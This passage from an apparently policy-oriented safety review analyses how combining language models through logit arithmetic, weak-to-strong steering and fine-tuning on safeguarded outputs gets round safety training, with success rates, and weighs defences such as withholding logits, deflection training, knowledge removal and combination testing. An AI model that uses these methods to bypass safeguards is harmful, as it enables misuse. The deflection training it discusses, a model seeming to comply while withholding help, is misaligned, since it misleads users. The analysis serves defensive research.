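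Wang and colleagues report no such test for SSD. Xu, Jiang and colleagues mention the risk for SafeDecoding and suggest choosing its settings at random, but leave this for future work. Cai and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to find a prompt that works on the large model but not on the draft model, especially when the two have different vocabularies. They didn't test this, and the weak AutoDAN result shows that some prompts already come close without being designed to. Liu, Liu and colleagues call an attacker with full knowledge of TrajGuard an open challenge, and Dang and colleagues leave such attacks on TERM to future work.

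These defences run alongside the model, so an attacker running a downloaded open-weight model can leave them out and doesn't need a clever prompt.

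## How combining models can weaken safeguards

Because safety training is part of the model's weights, it is harder to leave out than a defence such as SSD, but combining models can get around it too.

*Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that a small unsafe model can steer a much larger safe one into giving harmful answers more than 99% of the time. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou et al., 2024) found that stronger safety training can make a model more harmful when that training is reversed. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse a combination of models that are each safe alone. On one task, the combination succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*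 (Kaunismaa, Griffin et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers helped close about 40% of the gap between the two in a hazardous capability.

Zhao's and Zhou's teams made a safety-trained model produce harmful text itself. In the work of Jones and Kaunismaa, the strong model gives only the kind of help its developer intended, and a weaker model with fewer safeguards uses that help to produce the harmful output.

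These findings don't yet show that combining models is a serious danger. It is one only if people who want to misuse a model have the access they need to combine it with another, the combination gives them something they couldn't get more easily another way, and developers can't easily prevent it.

### Who has the logits and weights

The owner of a closed model can withhold the access needed to change its logits, activations or weights, and most of its users get only text.

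However, some closed models have given users access to logits through their programming interfaces, as Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strategic Deflection*. Liu and colleagues' test on GPT-3.5 showed that how much this access matters depends on how many tokens' probabilities a user can see. A closed model's weights could also leak or be stolen, and whoever obtained them could then use them like those of an open-weight model.

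Apart from such cases, the 99% figure is about open-weight models. That is a large restriction, because the strongest models are closed.

Stronger safety training gives an attacker more to reverse, as Zhou and colleagues found, but it also protects ordinary users. A model with little safety training is unsafe for everyone who uses it, whereas reversing the training takes effort and access. Stronger safety training is therefore still plainly better for a closed model whose logits stay private. The trade-off is less clear for an open-weight model, though users who never tamper with it still benefit from the training.

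### What combination adds for someone with the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can already fine-tune it, which can remove its refusals. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for dangerous abilities, said in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that refusal training is often easy to reverse once someone has the weights. People have also published models with the safety training already undone, such as the Dolphin models in the section on activations.

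Open-weight models often have weak safeguards, and a method for overriding refusals adds nothing when a model doesn't refuse. AISI found that safeguards barely got in the way when it tested recent open-weight models on cyberattack tasks. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

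For most people who have a model's weights, logit arithmetic is convenient but doesn't let them do anything new. It saves the cost of training, but LoRA already makes fine-tuning much cheaper, and the saving is largest for models that few people can afford to run.

Even if a developer found a way to make safety training resist fine-tuning, that protection might not stop someone from weakening the safeguards by combining the model's logits with another model's, because this doesn't change the weights. Developers who test only whether someone can retrain their model would miss this problem.

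This reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk that a model or method adds to what people can already do. The safety-floor argument for publishing blended models has the same form. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single step, but it can make a series of steps look harmless. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release passes the test while the total risk rises.

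Jones and colleagues argue that a strong model's marginal risk can be large even if it never gives a harmful answer. When other available models will do the harmful part of a task, the strong model can supply the skill they lack. Developers usually mention other models to show that their own adds little risk, but the availability of those models can also increase the risk that a developer's own model adds.

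### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How much skill a closed model can add depends on how far ahead of open-weight models it is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached its score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier.

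Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October. AISI had measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025.

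The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of eight to ten months on those with private data and four to six months on public ones, possibly because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. The 93-day figure may therefore understate the lag, and it doesn't measure hazardous ability.

Combining models matters less if open-weight models are only a few months behind the strongest models. Recovering 40% of a small gap adds little capability, and someone who wants a capable model without refusals can wait for open-weight models to catch up. A short lag is still a reason to worry about open-weight models themselves.

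Borrowed skill helps open-weight models most after a sudden advance in closed models, when the gap between them is wide. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that its estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up don't predict whether they will match those jumps as quickly. AISI regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare, and combining models could shorten that time just when defenders need it.

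Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. This matters less for combination, since outsiders can't borrow skills from a model they can't query.

### Why withholding logits does not stop transfer

Even when a model is closed, people can still train another model on its answers. In Yu and colleagues' mathematics tests, a student model trained on a teacher model's written answers did nearly as well as one trained on the teacher's probabilities, though the two methods also differed in other ways.

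Unlike in most of the earlier cases, the strong model's knowledge is added here to the weak model's willingness to comply.

Safeguards on a closed model mostly check whether a particular request or answer is dangerous. Each answer in Kaunismaa and colleagues' study was harmless by itself, so even a perfectly accurate filter of this kind would have let it through. The researchers estimate that safeguards reduced the open-weight model's gain by about a third compared with training on harmful answers. But the gain grew with each new release in the two families of closed models they tested, and harmless answers from a newer model helped more than harmful answers from an older one.

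The paper calls this elicitation, but some of it looks like transfer. The open-weight model gained much less, or nothing, when other material replaced the strong model's answers. Copying a more polished style can't account for all of the gain, because answers in a similar style on more distant subjects helped much less. This fits the rest of the evidence on distillation, in which the student model can learn things it didn't know before.

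The 40%, however, is a share of the difference between two scores for written answers, and nobody carried out the tasks. One serious mistake can make a long answer useless, and graders often miss such mistakes. When Kaunismaa and colleagues planted errors in answers, an earlier keyword-based scoring method caught 10.5% of them. Their own method, which compares each part of an answer with reference answers, did better but still caught only 50.9%. It agreed with human experts on 88% of pairs of answers, compared with 75% for keywords and 72% for choosing the longer answer.

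The models in the main test were also old by late 2026. A newer open-weight model would gain less from the same teacher, though a newer teacher would increase the gain.

### Restricting probability outputs

The simplest response for the owner of a closed model is to return only text, or at most a few probabilities, and to stop users from adjusting logits. This takes little effort and prevents most logit arithmetic. It also prevents honest users from making useful changes, such as the fixed logit adjustments that Cohen and colleagues used to improve models' reasoning.

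Restricting logit access addresses the way of combining models that a company already controls best. It doesn't limit the use of ordinary answers, and it can't apply to open-weight models. It is probably still worth doing for the strongest closed models, because logit access would let people use abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

### Training models to deflect

When users control the logits, a defence has to be in the model's own weights. Rachidy and colleagues observe that someone who can change the logits at every step can suppress a late refusal as well as an early one, so even deep safety training is vulnerable. They instead trained models to deflect, seeming to go along with a harmful request while giving only harmless information on a related subject. For example, a model asked how to steal from a museum might describe how museums protect their collections. An attack that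 suppresses refusals doesn't stop the model from answering this way.

They built 3,400 examples from 100 harmful requests and trained on 2,890 of them. Each example paired a harmless answer with a harmful one, and preference training taught the model to favour the harmless answer. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests for which one logit attack succeeded. The deep safety training in the second row is the kind Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed.

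| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 92.6 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Deep safety training | 59.4 | – | – |
| Deflection training | 34.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

That is a large improvement, and scores on general tests barely changed, though each test had only 100 questions. The result depends on the training method. When Rachidy and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 on the same examples with DPO, the method ThinkLogit used for its small model, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time. The version that worked used a related method, which adds a reward for reproducing the good answer. The DPO model had learned to prefer the harmless answers in the training examples, so a developer who looked only at the training results could have thought it was safe.

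All three models are small, and the study tested only one attack, which changes logits according to a fixed rule. An attack that uses a small unsafe model is harder to defend against because the model computes a new change at every token, based on the text so far. It could push the output towards harmful content as well as away from refusal. It is not yet known whether deflection would still work against such an attack, and testing this would be a good next experiment. Someone with the weights could also fine-tune the deflection away, as they could with refusals.

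Deflection can also mislead users. When a model refuses, the user knows it won't help. If a deflecting model misjudges an innocent request, the user gets an answer to a different question and may not notice. Some deflection seems to spread to requests that come without any attack. Llama 3.2 openly refused 95.8% of harmful requests before the training and 85.6% afterwards, although none of its answers were harmful. Confusing people with bad intentions may be desirable, but it is uncomfortable to deliberately train a model to look helpful while holding something back.

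### Removing hazardous knowledge

Refusal training teaches a model not to use its dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. Developers could instead exclude hazardous material from the training data, or try to remove the knowledge afterwards. Either approach should be more resistant to the methods in earlier sections, because those methods are generally good at bringing out abilities a model already has and much worse at supplying missing ones.

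Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to release a model's weights. The company is interested in this approach for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, but calls it an active research question, not an established solution.

One difficulty with removing dangerous knowledge from a model is that outside sources can supply it again. The material that helped Kaunismaa and colleagues' open-weight model was harmless in itself. To guard against this, developers would have to remove much ordinary science from open-weight models and stop closed models from explaining it, and neither option is attractive. Removal also suits some dangers better than others. It may be possible to leave out a rare technical fact, but skill at finding flaws in software is hard to separate from skill at writing and repairing it.

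Removing an ability could still make misuse harder. If someone has to rebuild it with thousands of questions to a closed model, the company running that model has a chance to notice. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that companies vet users before giving them access to advanced scientific help, or check who their customers are. These measures can take into account a pattern of use over time, unlike a filter on single answers. But they also burden honest researchers, and they don't stop a patient person from spreading requests over several companies.

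### Testing models in combination

Testing each model alone isn't enough if models that are safe individually can be dangerous when combined. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to test combinations before release and to keep testing them afterwards, since any new model could change the result. They found that misuse generally succeeded more often when either model was stronger.

The developer of a new closed model can test it with a few of the strongest open-weight models that rarely refuse, and the developer of a new open-weight model can test it with a few of the best closed models. This takes far fewer tests than trying every combination, since twenty models make 190 pairs, not counting groups of three. A few good tests would probably catch most of the important problems, because weaker partners should usually add less.

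Current frameworks partly address this risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists access to other AI models, interactions with them, and vulnerability to the removal of guardrails among the possible sources of risk that developers should consider. But listing a source of risk is weaker than requiring a test for it, and a developer could read "interactions" as covering AI agents that work together but not a person who uses two companies' models in sequence.

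The same chapter has fairly strong rules on repeating assessments. Developers have to update their risk report when they have good reason to think its case for safety no longer holds, for example because the model has had more training or new developments cast doubt on earlier tests. A rival's new open-weight model could well count as such a development, but the chapter doesn't give it as an example. For their most capable models, developers generally have to provide an update every six months anyway, though that is long compared with a lag of 93 days.

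Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, addresses other companies' models mainly in terms of marginal risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other models pose similar risks, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small, which is a useful check against small increases in risk adding up.

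But the comparison covers only whether other models make Anthropic's relatively less dangerous, and Jones and colleagues argue that they can also make it more dangerous. The policy's list of what a risk report must contain doesn't include a test of models in combination. The policy also recommends, more broadly, that all developers show that using their products won't make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Taken literally, that covers a person who uses a product together with something else, but developers may not test for this.

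Developers of open-weight models have come closest to a suitable test, by training their own models to be as dangerous as possible. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported doing this with the open-weight model gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity, and compared the retrained model with other open and closed models. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. In 2026, Thinking Machines Lab ran a worst-case fine-tuning study on its Inkling models, alongside safety tests by the lab itself and four outside organisations. The lab concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models.

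Besides Inkling's capabilities, Thinking Machines Lab considered whether the model was easier to use or adapt for harm than others. It also wants to judge whether the wider world is ready for a release, and to widen access in stages as defences improve. But an assessment at release can't cover combinations with models that don't exist yet. The company published its account at the end of July, and in September Allspark's researchers showed that Inkling-Small could be trained to help models from other developers. Their tests used harmless grid puzzles, but testing Inkling-Small alone would not have measured that ability.

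Kaunismaa and colleagues advise developers of open-weight models to allow for future progress in closed models when they test before release. This is good advice but hard to follow, because they must predict how much a stronger teacher will add. The developer of a new closed model has an easier task, because it can check how much its model's ordinary answers improve the open-weight models that people already have. Only this developer can still act on what it finds, by restricting access or changing its safeguards, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.
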